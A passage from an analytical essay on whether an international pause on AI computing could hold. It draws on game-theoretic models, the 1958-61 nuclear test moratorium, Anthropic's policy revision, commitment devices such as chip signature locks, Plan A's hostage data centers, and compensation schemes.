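The cost of pausing matters even more than the table suggests. Gan sets it at a quarter of the cost of developing AI, which seems too low given the losses from idle data centers. If pausing cost 0.4 instead of 0.2, the countries would need a window of almost 11 months, and the agreement could hold only until about month 4. At 0.5, the agreement could not start. A pause that is expensive at home can therefore withstand less fear of a rival, because the country loses less by ending it.

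The game's risks are also lower than in the technological scenario behind it, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. When Gan uses the scenario's risks in the game, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to a breakout. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only at month 6.1, after safety research has made a race more survivable, and by month 10.4 monitoring is too expensive. In a version where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that it holds only until month 0.1.

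Safety research also helps by lowering the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, requiring the follower to do as much of it as the leader cuts that risk by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting, which adds more than six months. The extra time disappears if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

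### Rivals that are nearly equal

A pause is harder to sustain between countries with similar capabilities. At the start of the pause, a follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side would buy. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

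If the countries are also equally advanced, a country that cheats is ahead immediately, so catching up is no longer a useful measure. Gan instead uses the lead the cheater needs before the other side can't recover, measured in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is enough, then at the baseline cost, no agreement can start. If the cheater needs nine months, the pause can hold until month 5.7, and if it needs twelve, until month 12.4.

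Even in the main example, a breakout might not be decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader for a while. But after the restart, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6. Gan's dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

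### If nobody installs more chips

The response window shrinks because Gan takes as given that computing power keeps growing during the pause, but Gan acknowledges that a pause could change what people invest.

A soft pause combined with a freeze on new chips would remove this reason for the window to shrink. A country that broke out of the pause in month 24 would have the same hardware as on the first day and would need just as long to catch up. Monitoring that was affordable at the start would stay affordable.

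Gan's formula for equal rivals shows how much slower growth would help. If a twelve-month lead is decisive, the response window $d$ months into the pause is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left[1 + \left(e^{12\gamma} - 1\right)e^{-\gamma d}\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. If computing power doubles every six months, the window becomes too short at month 12.4. If it doubles once a year, that happens at about month 22. With no growth, the window stays at twelve months.

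*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an older forum post, reached a similar view without a model. It favored including some computing hardware in an enforced global pause, and expected a Western halt to large training runs to have more ambiguous effects if chip production continued.

A freeze would not remove the fear altogether, because the idle chips would still be there. But monitoring would be cheaper, since a country planning a breakout would have to power up machines that were supposed to be off, and inspectors might notice that more easily than a change in what running machines were doing.

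Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Even the lowest estimate that Barnett cites, a threefold gain each year, is close to the fourfold yearly growth in computing power that Gan assumes. If researchers kept improving algorithms at that rate, each idle chip would become more useful for a breakout, and the window would shrink almost as fast as before.

One drawback of letting existing models keep serving customers is that owners who are still earning money have a reason to keep buying chips, and those chips could shorten the response window. A government could allow the service but freeze chip purchases.

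### When the restart comes first

A breakout takes time, so a firm restart date can make it pointless. Suppose a 24-month pause has six months left and the follower would need 7.1 months to catch up. Even if the leader never noticed the breakout, it would still be ahead when it restarted.

In Gan's 36-month example, cheating can no longer succeed after month 31.8. Halving the cost of monitoring gives that same date because cheating can still be deterred until then.

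With the same catch-up times, the protection in a 24-month pause would begin at about month 16.5, before monitoring becomes too expensive at month 18.9, so the pause could last its full term. In a 12-month pause, no breakout begun after the first day would succeed in time. The longest pause without a dangerous gap is about 26 months (18.9 months plus the critical window). For equal rivals who consider a twelve-month lead decisive, the limit is just over 19 months. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which prompted Gan's analysis, proposes a five-year pause, which would need much cheaper monitoring or slower chip growth.

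This reasoning depends on both countries believing the pause will end on schedule. A follower that expects an extension also expects more time to catch up, so even talk of extending the pause could revive the temptation to cheat. A follower that cheats but doesn't catch up still narrows the gap, and Gan's payoffs don't include that smaller gain.

### When each side waits for the other to stop

The countries in Gan's example have no difficulty switching off together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies that first step. In its model, two companies (the paper suggests they could also be countries) advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves. Pushing the more advanced of the two technologies further risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

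If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances past the point where the growth in its profits from advancing alone no longer makes up for the risk. A company can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

If detection is slow, the first company to stop falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues. Stopping first may then be worse than racing, in which case each company keeps racing because it expects the other to. Slow detection therefore makes endless racing possible but not inevitable, since the companies could still agree to stop together.

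Suppose advancing raises a company's profits at a rate of $\alpha$, a rival's advance lowers them at a rate of $\beta$, disaster arrives at a rate of $\lambda$, and companies discount future profits at a rate of $r$. Racing forever can sustain itself if the detection rate is below

$$\bar\omega = \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda - \alpha + \beta}.$$

In one example, $r = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 1$, so $\bar\omega$ is 1/15. An endless race becomes possible only once news of a stop takes an average of 15 periods to arrive. That is a very long delay, given that disaster would arrive after one period on average.

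The companies need far better detection if each suspects that the other will never stop under any circumstances. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop:

- If news takes three periods on average, the companies can still stop together on an agreed date, although they might also race forever.
- If it takes one period, they always race.
- If it takes half a period, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow soon enough.

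Speeding up detection from three periods to one makes matters worse, because a company can then keep advancing on the agreed date, see whether its rival has really stopped, and stop later with little loss. Neither company stops if both reason this way.

This is mainly a warning about the first day of a compute pause. Two countries could try switching off in small matched steps, so that neither gains much by going second. The result applies less well to the following months, because the companies in the model can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that if companies could restart, the threat of doing so might support an earlier stop.

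A second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets companies pause and resume freely. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when AI capabilities get ahead of it. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back. If it is high enough, racing cannot sustain itself, because a company in front would rather wait than press on. Holding back becomes harder when a company can hide its best models until release, since it can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

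Greater danger from the technology favors restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's second model, but in Gan's model it can make the threat to restart unbelievable. This difference matters most if one country would still gain from a breakout however dangerous the technology was. Deterring that country takes a believable threat, and fear of disaster may stop its victim from carrying the threat out.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

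In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons with hardly any agreed monitoring, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They had signed no treaty and had no inspectors on one another's territory. Each had hurried to finish tests beforehand, and the United States carried out 77 that year. Governments expecting a compute pause might likewise rush to train models before it begins.

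President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for one year. He extended the offer to the end of 1959 and then declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

The negotiators in Geneva could not agree on how to detect underground tests. American scientists worried that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. The United States wanted about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union, which regarded inspection as a cover for spying, offered three. In Gan's terms, one side needed more monitoring than the other would accept. But Gan's model leaves out the main Soviet objection, which was the loss of secrecy. Inspections of data centers could raise the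 same objection, since they might reveal military work or a company's designs.

At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb on September 1 and carried out more than fifty tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had prepared in secret. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July.

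The United States learned of the resumption at once and held a small underground test two weeks later, but it took almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. In Gan's model, each month needed to restart shortens the response window by a month. An eight-month delay would cut the window from twelve months to four, so the agreement could not start at the baseline cost of monitoring.

President Kennedy said in March 1962 that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for nuclear tests that might never happen. He also ruled out another moratorium without inspections. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all but underground tests in 1963, the United States kept up a program for resuming atmospheric tests if the treaty failed.

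Staying ready to restart would matter in a compute pause too. If its engineers have left and its cooling systems have decayed, a country may detect a rival's breakout in time and still be unable to respond. Keeping idle sites well maintained would shorten the delay in responding, but it would also make it easier for the country's own government to break out.

The moratorium lasted 34 months, longer than Gan's baseline date, despite little monitoring. It ended when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing during the Berlin crisis, and neither side had caught the other in a secret test. The crisis may have changed what Soviet leaders wanted from the moratorium, which Gan's model can't represent because its payoffs are fixed. One case can't show how common this is, but a plan that covered only secret cheating would not have covered this open resumption.

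### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have faced a similar problem without any agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a real example of a company promising restraint on its own.

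Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, promising not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment but kept the safeguards already in place.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competition. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions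 to avoid slowing development*.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that getting responsible companies to slow down alone was a bad idea and had never been the purpose of such policies. He also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment about risk, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to pause, perhaps for years. A government that ties a pause to a danger threshold should therefore not let whoever would lose from the pause decide when a model has crossed it.

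In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objected that a company has not committed to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time, and recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders consider the commitments broken, and asks why any other company should make one if Anthropic can't.

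Anthropic's old policy eventually listed fear of a rival as a reason to relax its safeguards, though the company rewrote the policy instead of invoking that clause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed the company to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency. The second version also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

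Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, were at first mostly critical of the change but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

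Anthropic changed its mind partly because of new information, such as how little its tests could prove. But the problem of competitors was already known. METR, a research organization that helped develop such policies, had discussed it in its first post about them, and Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery either. Anthropic's promise looked useful when the day for keeping it was far off, and the company changed it as that day approached. Because Anthropic never paused, the case is evidence of how such a promise weakens in advance, but it doesn't show how long a company would keep its machines idle.

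Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These statements fit the assumption that rivals prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but the executives gave up little by making them. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. It neither limits how fast they develop AI nor sets penalties, and Gan expects it not to slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

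## Choosing rules that make an early end harder

Anthropic could drop its promise because nobody outside the company had to agree. A government can give up some of that freedom in advance, either by giving someone else a say over the restart or by ensuring that a restart would hurt its own interests. This is called a commitment device. No government has used one on data centers, and the two schemes designed for AI have not been put into practice, so the evidence on how well these devices work comes from gas exports, election law, central banks and arms control.

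The table lists the devices roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is a matter of judgment, and a good statute can outlast a badly drafted treaty.

| Device | Who could undo it | How fast | Cost of undoing it | Pressure it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president, a successor or a court | A day | Almost none | None for long |
| Statute | A new majority, or an executive that stops enforcing it | Months, or a day without enforcement | Votes and lawsuits | Lobbying of ministers |
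| Supermajority rule | A simple majority, unless the rule is in the constitution | Days to years | A public fight | A change of government |
| Independent body | The legislature, or a leader who replaces its members | Days to months | Public alarm | Present bias |
| Treaty | Any member that gives notice | Often 6 to 12 months | The rival restarts too | Fear of a rival |
| Technical lock | All the key holders together, or engineers who break it | A week by agreement, perhaps months by force | Concessions to the other key holders | Idle costs and lobbying at home |
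| Assets held hostage | The rival that holds them, if it agrees | As long as the talks take | The loss of the assets if talks fail | Fear of a rival |

### Orders, laws and two-thirds majorities

A pause on gas-export approvals shows how quickly a president's decision can be undone. On January 26, 2024, the Biden administration stopped approving new exports of liquefied natural gas to countries without a U.S. free-trade agreement, so that the Energy Department could study the effects on prices and the climate. The pause had no end date, and plants that already had approval kept exporting. Sixteen states sued, and on July 1 a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the pause. The department appealed, approved one project off the coast of Mexico at the end of August and left the big projects waiting. On January 20, 2025, his first day in office, Donald Trump ordered reviews to resume. By February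 14 the department had conditionally approved a large export terminal in Louisiana.

The lawsuit barely shortened the gas pause, because officials who supported it still controlled the approvals. The new president could end it with just a signature. Slow paperwork wouldn't protect a compute pause in the same way. A gas exporter needs a permit to ship, but the owner of idle chips could switch them on within days of a judge suspending the order. A government could make restarting slower by cancelling every large site's permission to run and requiring a new license for the restart.

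A statute is harder to repeal, because in the United States that normally takes a majority of the House, 60 of 100 senators and the president's signature. But somebody still has to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law, with large majorities from both parties, to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously, and it took effect on January 19, 2025. The next day Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he kept extending the delay for the rest of the year while negotiators arranged a sale. A pause law could guard against this by letting outsiders sue when the government fails to enforce it, as some American environmental laws do.

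Most legislatures can't bind their successors. A later majority can repeal whatever an earlier one passed, including any clause that forbids repeal. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of all members of Parliament, or 434 votes, to call an early election. On October 28, 2019, Boris Johnson's government got only 299. The next day the House of Commons passed a short law setting an election date, which needed just a simple majority. (It received 438 votes, enough to satisfy the old rule as well, but the government no longer had to count on that.)

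Constitutional rules are harder to change. Germany has had a constitutional limit on government borrowing since 2009, and a governing coalition collapsed in November 2024 after quarreling over it. The parties that wanted to borrow more needed a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which they won in March 2025. They held the vote in the outgoing parliament because their opponents had just won enough seats in the new one to block the change. But few governments could amend a constitution in time for a compute pause, and a two-year emergency measure hardly belongs in one.

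Even an ordinary statute helps, because owners who want a restart must then persuade a legislature, in public, instead of one minister. A statute that allows the chips to run again only after a legislative vote is stronger than one that requires an agency to keep them off, because delay and deadlock in the legislature then extend the pause.

### Handing the decision to an independent body

A government can also appoint people who want the pause more than it does. Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued for putting someone in charge of the central bank who dislikes inflation more than society does. A government that controls the money supply faces the same problem as in the flood-plain example. It is tempted to create surprise inflation because that briefly raises employment, but the public learns to expect inflation, and the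 country ends up with more of it and no extra jobs.

In a simplified version of the model, the policymaker chooses inflation of

$$\pi = \frac{k}{\chi} - \frac{z}{1+\chi}.$$

Here $k$ is how far the policymaker would like to push output above its normal level, $z$ is an unforeseen shock to output, and $\chi$ is the weight on keeping inflation low. A stricter banker has a higher $\chi$, which shrinks $k/\chi$, the useless inflation that everyone expects, but also the response to shocks. Rogoff showed that the best banker is stricter than society, though not infinitely strict.

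The earlier example of a 24-month pause, which impatient ministers ended at month 12, shows the same trade-off. A panel that is just as impatient but cares twice as much about safety would count each month's benefit as 6, where the ministers counted 3. The monthly cost never reaches 6, so the panel would complete the term. But if researchers announced a partial solution in month 6 that halved the benefit of every further month, the best course would be to stop at month 9. The panel would stop at month 12 and waste only 0.75 units. A panel that cared three times as much as the ministers would carry on until month 21 and waste 12 units, as much as the ministers did.

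Independent central banks have a good record on the whole. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no visible loss of growth. The economist Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause. Banks and other lenders dislike inflation, and a country where they are politically strong may get both an independent central bank and low inflation.

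If Posen is right, a pause authority would be in a weak position, because the best-organized groups would oppose it. A central bank also makes decisions for decades and can earn trust by hitting a target that everyone can check each month. A pause authority would face one large decision, and it would struggle to show that it had succeeded, because people would also see no catastrophe if there had never been any danger.

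Politicians can also take away an agency's independence. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, removed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation passed 80 percent in 2022. In May 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court let President Trump keep two officials out of their posts on labor boards while they challenged their dismissals, although Congress had protected their terms. The Court described the Federal Reserve as a special case, but a new agency overseeing the pause could not count on the same treatment.

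So a panel is most useful against ordinary impatience, when ministers privately want the pause to run its full term and would welcome someone else to blame for it. It protects the pause much less against a government elected to end it.

### Promises to other countries

A treaty gives a country's partners a reason to object if it ends the pause early. They can also restart their own AI computing, so a country risks more by leaving a treaty than by repealing a domestic law. But leaving is usually legal after a notice period, as it would be under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by giving the required six months' notice in December 2001, and he did not ask Congress for approval.

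Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* compares two arms-control agreements. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last of them expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years after it took effect. Even that would be long enough for a two-year compute pause, but the Iran deal cost the United States very little money, while a soft pause would be ruinous for some of its largest companies.

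A treaty may also bind one side more than the other. NIPP (2026), a U.S. defense think tank, argues that China wants international limits on AI because it intends to cheat. In its view, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China did. NIPP compares this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. Whatever China's intentions are, a treaty binds a government more tightly where courts and journalists can act on a breach. The two schemes designed for AI try to avoid this problem by building the rule into the hardware, where it works the same way in every country.

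### Chips that need permission every week

In Buterin's scheme, manufacturers would fit each industrial AI chip with a secure component that lets it run only if it receives three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. A signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any chip can check. Because the signatures would not name a particular device, every chip in the world could use them once they were published, so there would be no practical way to release one country's data centers and keep another's switched off.

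Under a legal ban, chips run unless somebody stops them. Buterin's scheme reverses that default, so chips stop unless all three bodies sign. Any one body can begin a pause by withholding its signature, but ending the pause takes all three. If a minister's donors demand a restart in month six, the minister has no power to order one. Fear of a rival should also weaken, because the rival's chips need the same signatures to run.

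Requiring all three bodies to sign every week creates a risk of accidental shutdowns. Suppose each body independently misses its deadline one week in a thousand, through a technical fault or a dispute over staff. The chance that at least one fails in a given week is about 0.3 percent, and the chance of an accidental worldwide shutdown over a year is about 14 percent. If two signatures out of three were enough, the yearly chance would fall to about 1 in 6,400. But then no body could begin a pause alone, and two could end it over the third's objection.

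A missed deadline need not be a disaster, since the body could sign a day late. A day's outage would cost the example site about \$23 million, based on \$700 million a month. Letting each signature last four weeks would prevent most accidental outages, but a deliberate pause could then take up to four weeks to begin.

One body could also keep the chips off after the planned end date, perhaps to extract a concession. The bodies could reduce this risk by signing in advance for the weeks after that date, provided the chips contained a clock that owners could not change.

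Two practical problems are harder to solve. First, the lock works only on chips made with it. If owners replace their chips every four years, some chips without the lock would stay in use for four years after manufacturers began fitting it, so a government that wants to use the lock in 2029 would have needed to start in 2025. Second, a state that has the chips in its own buildings can pay engineers to remove the lock. Even if they succeeded on only some of the chips, the state could run those while its rivals' machines stayed off.

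### Computing power held hostage

The second scheme is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction".

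Plan A, which is not a soft pause, slows AI research but lets companies keep building data centers. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explains that if the deal collapsed after several years, both countries would race with far more computing power than when they signed it. The hostage arrangement is meant to remove this danger. He wants a collapse to return both countries roughly to where they started, which means destroying the data centers built in the meantime.

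Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

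The arrangement has two parts, and Kokotajlo recommends using both:

1. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States.
2. In case somebody found a way around the codes, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's sites. The staff would probably destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands.

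The foreign sites are meant to reduce the risk of escalation. Missiles aimed at data centers outside Washington could start a world war, whereas troops crossing from China into Mongolia might not. Kokotajlo concedes that the troop crossing would still be very frightening and could lead to war.

#### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Forethought's main doubt is whether the wronged country would actually punish a cheater. Fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking first under nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it could stop the wronged country from responding, because if it destroyed the cheater's data centers, it would lose its own.

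The threat to destroy a rival's chips could weaken as a government's own economy comes to depend on the chips it would lose in return. As a rough illustration, suppose the government values what it would lose from a rival's successful breakout at 100, and destroying the rival's chips would stop the breakout. If the chips it would lose in return are worth 5, it should act once it thinks a breakout is more than 5 percent likely. If they are worth 60, it should wait until it is 60 percent sure. A cheater could then avoid a response by creating enough doubt to keep the government below 60 percent, which is much easier than keeping it below 5 percent.

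The threat may be weakest when China makes it. Forethought notes that both countries would keep roughly as much computing power as they had before the deal in storage, safe from destruction. In the plan's projections for 2040, China has a little more than half as much computing power as the United States. After mutual destruction it would have only a tenth as much as the United States, so punishing an American breach would leave China further behind. The rival would also have to destroy factories and robots, as well as chips, to prevent quick rebuilding.

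Kokotajlo answers that destruction ought to be expensive, because if it were cheap, a country could threaten it over a tariff. He wants the cost to be high enough that governments would accept it only to prevent something worse. He also accepts that a bluff could fail. A future American president might see real progress on safety, decide to go ahead with superintelligence and correctly guess that nobody would wreck the world economy over a modest risk. He thinks this would still be better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

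That reply is reasonable for a plan meant mainly to buy time. It is less reassuring if the pause must last its term, because a president who thinks the risk is modest is the kind who would end it early.

One way to make the threat credible, Forethought suggests, is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a breach. That would bring back the risk of accidents in a worse form. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged it a false alarm. An automatic system would have no officer to make that judgment, and signs of forbidden AI research are far more ambiguous than signs of a missile launch.

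#### Abuse of the switch and refusal to sign

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises this ambiguity too. Nuclear powers can use early-warning radar to detect each other's launches, but experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The critique also criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes before governments reach for the switch. In the scenario, an American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until one gives way. One of the plan's authors replied that the group would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present.

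If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China could also gain by using the switch to trigger destruction on both sides, and an unstable leader in either country could trigger it for no good reason. Buterin views the switch more favorably. In comments reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he prefers a button that stops everyone to one that lets its holder disable enemies and exempt itself. A button that stops everyone does concentrate less power, but it can still do far more damage to one country than to another, even if it treats their chips the same way.

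Many people doubt that anyone would sign. Mowshowitz collects objections that China would never accept permanent inferiority, that America would never accept equality, and that Canadian voters would not let China build thousands of data centers in their country. He thinks Canada is among the easier problems if it is paid enough. Kokotajlo says that another country could host the data centers instead, and that a host would gain influence because it could destroy the sites itself. 80,000 Hours reports that Plan A's authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance that the plan or something like it happens. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that they also give the deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being badly weakened within ten years. If that risk is constant over time, it is about 12 percent over two years.

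A two-year soft pause would have less need for hostages if it came with a freeze on new chips, because there would be little new capacity to destroy. Forethought leans toward starting with a freeze because countries can build more chips later, but few would agree to destroy chips they already have. Hostages make more sense alongside a training ban that lets owners keep buying hardware for customers. The new chips could carry the rival's lock, while older ones would not have it.

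In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic went further and proposed destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, so that a restart would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world with few other chips. The proposal is too strong for a temporary pause, because a government that wants its data centers back in two years can't use a measure that takes at least ten to undo.

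### What a bound government gives up

Strong devices also stop a government from ending a pause for good reasons. Researchers might solve the problem in month six. A pandemic might begin in month eight, when idle chips could help design a vaccine, or a hostile country might launch cyberattacks that only large AI systems could repel. Under Buterin's scheme, a government would have to persuade three international bodies and accept that every other country's chips would come back on too.

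Keeping rigid promises has hurt countries badly before. In the 1930s, many kept their currencies tied to gold long after the Depression had made this painful. Eichengreen and Sachs found in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (1985) that countries that broke the promise early recovered sooner.

A government can keep some freedom by writing an escape clause that carries a penalty for using it. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann 1992) adds such a clause to Rogoff's model. The government appoints a strict central banker but can overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. When shocks are small, overruling isn't worth the penalty, and the banker can ignore the government. When a shock is large, the banker changes policy just enough to keep the government from stepping in. The country gets low inflation in ordinary times and flexibility in a crisis, usually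 without anybody using the clause. Lohmann showed that this works better than having a strict banker whom the government can never overrule, or one it can overrule without penalty.

Canada has a clause like this. The finance minister can overrule the central bank, but only by issuing and publishing a written directive, and the governor is widely expected to resign if that happens. No minister has used the power since Parliament created it in 1967.

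Victorian Britain allowed exceptions to a banking rule but made them expensive. An 1844 act limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue. In the financial panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government told the bank it could exceed the limit if it charged borrowers a very high interest rate, 8 percent in 1847 and 10 percent in the later two panics. Only borrowers in real trouble would pay so much. The permission alone calmed the panics of 1847 and 1866, and the bank exceeded the limit only in 1857.

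For a compute pause, the clause might charge ministers for every month they cut from the term. In the table, which uses the running example, the charge is 2 units a month. Impatient ministers count the monthly benefit of the pause as 3, and avoiding the charge adds 2, for a total of 5. The cost doesn't reach 5 until month 24.

| Who can end the pause early | Net gain given up if there is no news | If researchers find half a solution at month 6 | If they find a full solution at month 6 |
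|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers, at no charge | 12 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A panel that cares twice as much about safety | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A panel that cares three times as much | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Ministers, at a charge of 2 a month | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 18.75 | 63 |

The charge doesn't count as a loss because somebody else receives it. The moderate panel does best, but only because the example assumes that a government can find such people and won't interfere with them. The escape clause does nearly as well without that assumption. It would also let ministers act in an emergency. If a cyberattack raised the monthly cost of the pause to 7, they would restart despite the charge, whereas the strictest panel would refuse.

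A penalty for ending the pause early has to hurt the ministers who make that decision. They may not mind paying with taxpayers' money, so a public explanation, a recorded vote or a promised resignation might restrain them more than a payment would. The penalty also has to be large enough that ministers won't accept it whenever owners complain, but not so large that they would never use the clause allowing an early end.

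### The case for leaving the government free

Some economists doubt that these devices solve the problem. Bennett McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, argued that delegation only moves it, because a government tempted to create surprise inflation will be just as tempted to overrule whoever prevents it. Similarly, a government that would end a pause in month 12 might repeal the statute or replace the panel in month 11. The gas pause and Turkey's central bank support McCallum. But many governments that could abolish their central bank's independence have kept it for decades, which suggests that a modest obstacle can be enough when the temptation isn't strong.

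Voters may also fairly object if they elect a party that campaigned against the pause and a device still keeps the chips off. Overriding their choice is easier to defend when the pause has a clear end after two years than when it could last indefinitely.

A country that pauses alone has another reason to stay free to end the pause early, since it may need to restart quickly if a rival pulls ahead. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and approach China afterward. He suggests requiring American companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training. He expects this to slow Chinese progress too, because Chinese developers borrow so much from American ones. A government could relax such a rule at any time, so trying it would carry little risk.

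Another option, which Strotz also recognized, is to choose a plan that takes less binding to keep. Plan A does this in part. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to the plan, explains that a long freeze would probably fall apart, so the plan lets AI advance as fast as safety allows and gives the public a share of the wealth. People who benefit from an agreement have less reason to abandon it.

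Binding rules may also prevent a pause from starting. Legislators who would accept a pause they can reverse may vote against an irreversible one, and a rival may refuse to sign anything that gives foreigners control of its chips. In the running example, even impatient ministers with complete freedom achieve 36 of the 48 units of net gain. If insisting on a perfect commitment device cut the chance of enacting the pause by more than a quarter, the government would do better without one.

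## Paying compensation from escrow

Binding rules make it harder for owners to restart idle data centers, but don't reduce their wish to do so. Compensation can weaken that wish, because an owner who is paid to keep a data center off loses less by waiting, and may even hope the pause lasts if the largest payment comes at the end. No government has paid for a compute pause, so the evidence comes from worked examples, climate economics, Germany's coal plants and a fund that was supposed to keep Ecuador's oil in the ground.

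### Why owners would doubt a promise

Suppose a government promises to pay every chip owner a large sum when a 24-month pause ends. The promise helps at first, because owners who believe it will fight the pause less. But by month 24 the chips have already stayed off, so the government gains nothing by paying. The promise is therefore time-inconsistent, and owners can see this from the start.

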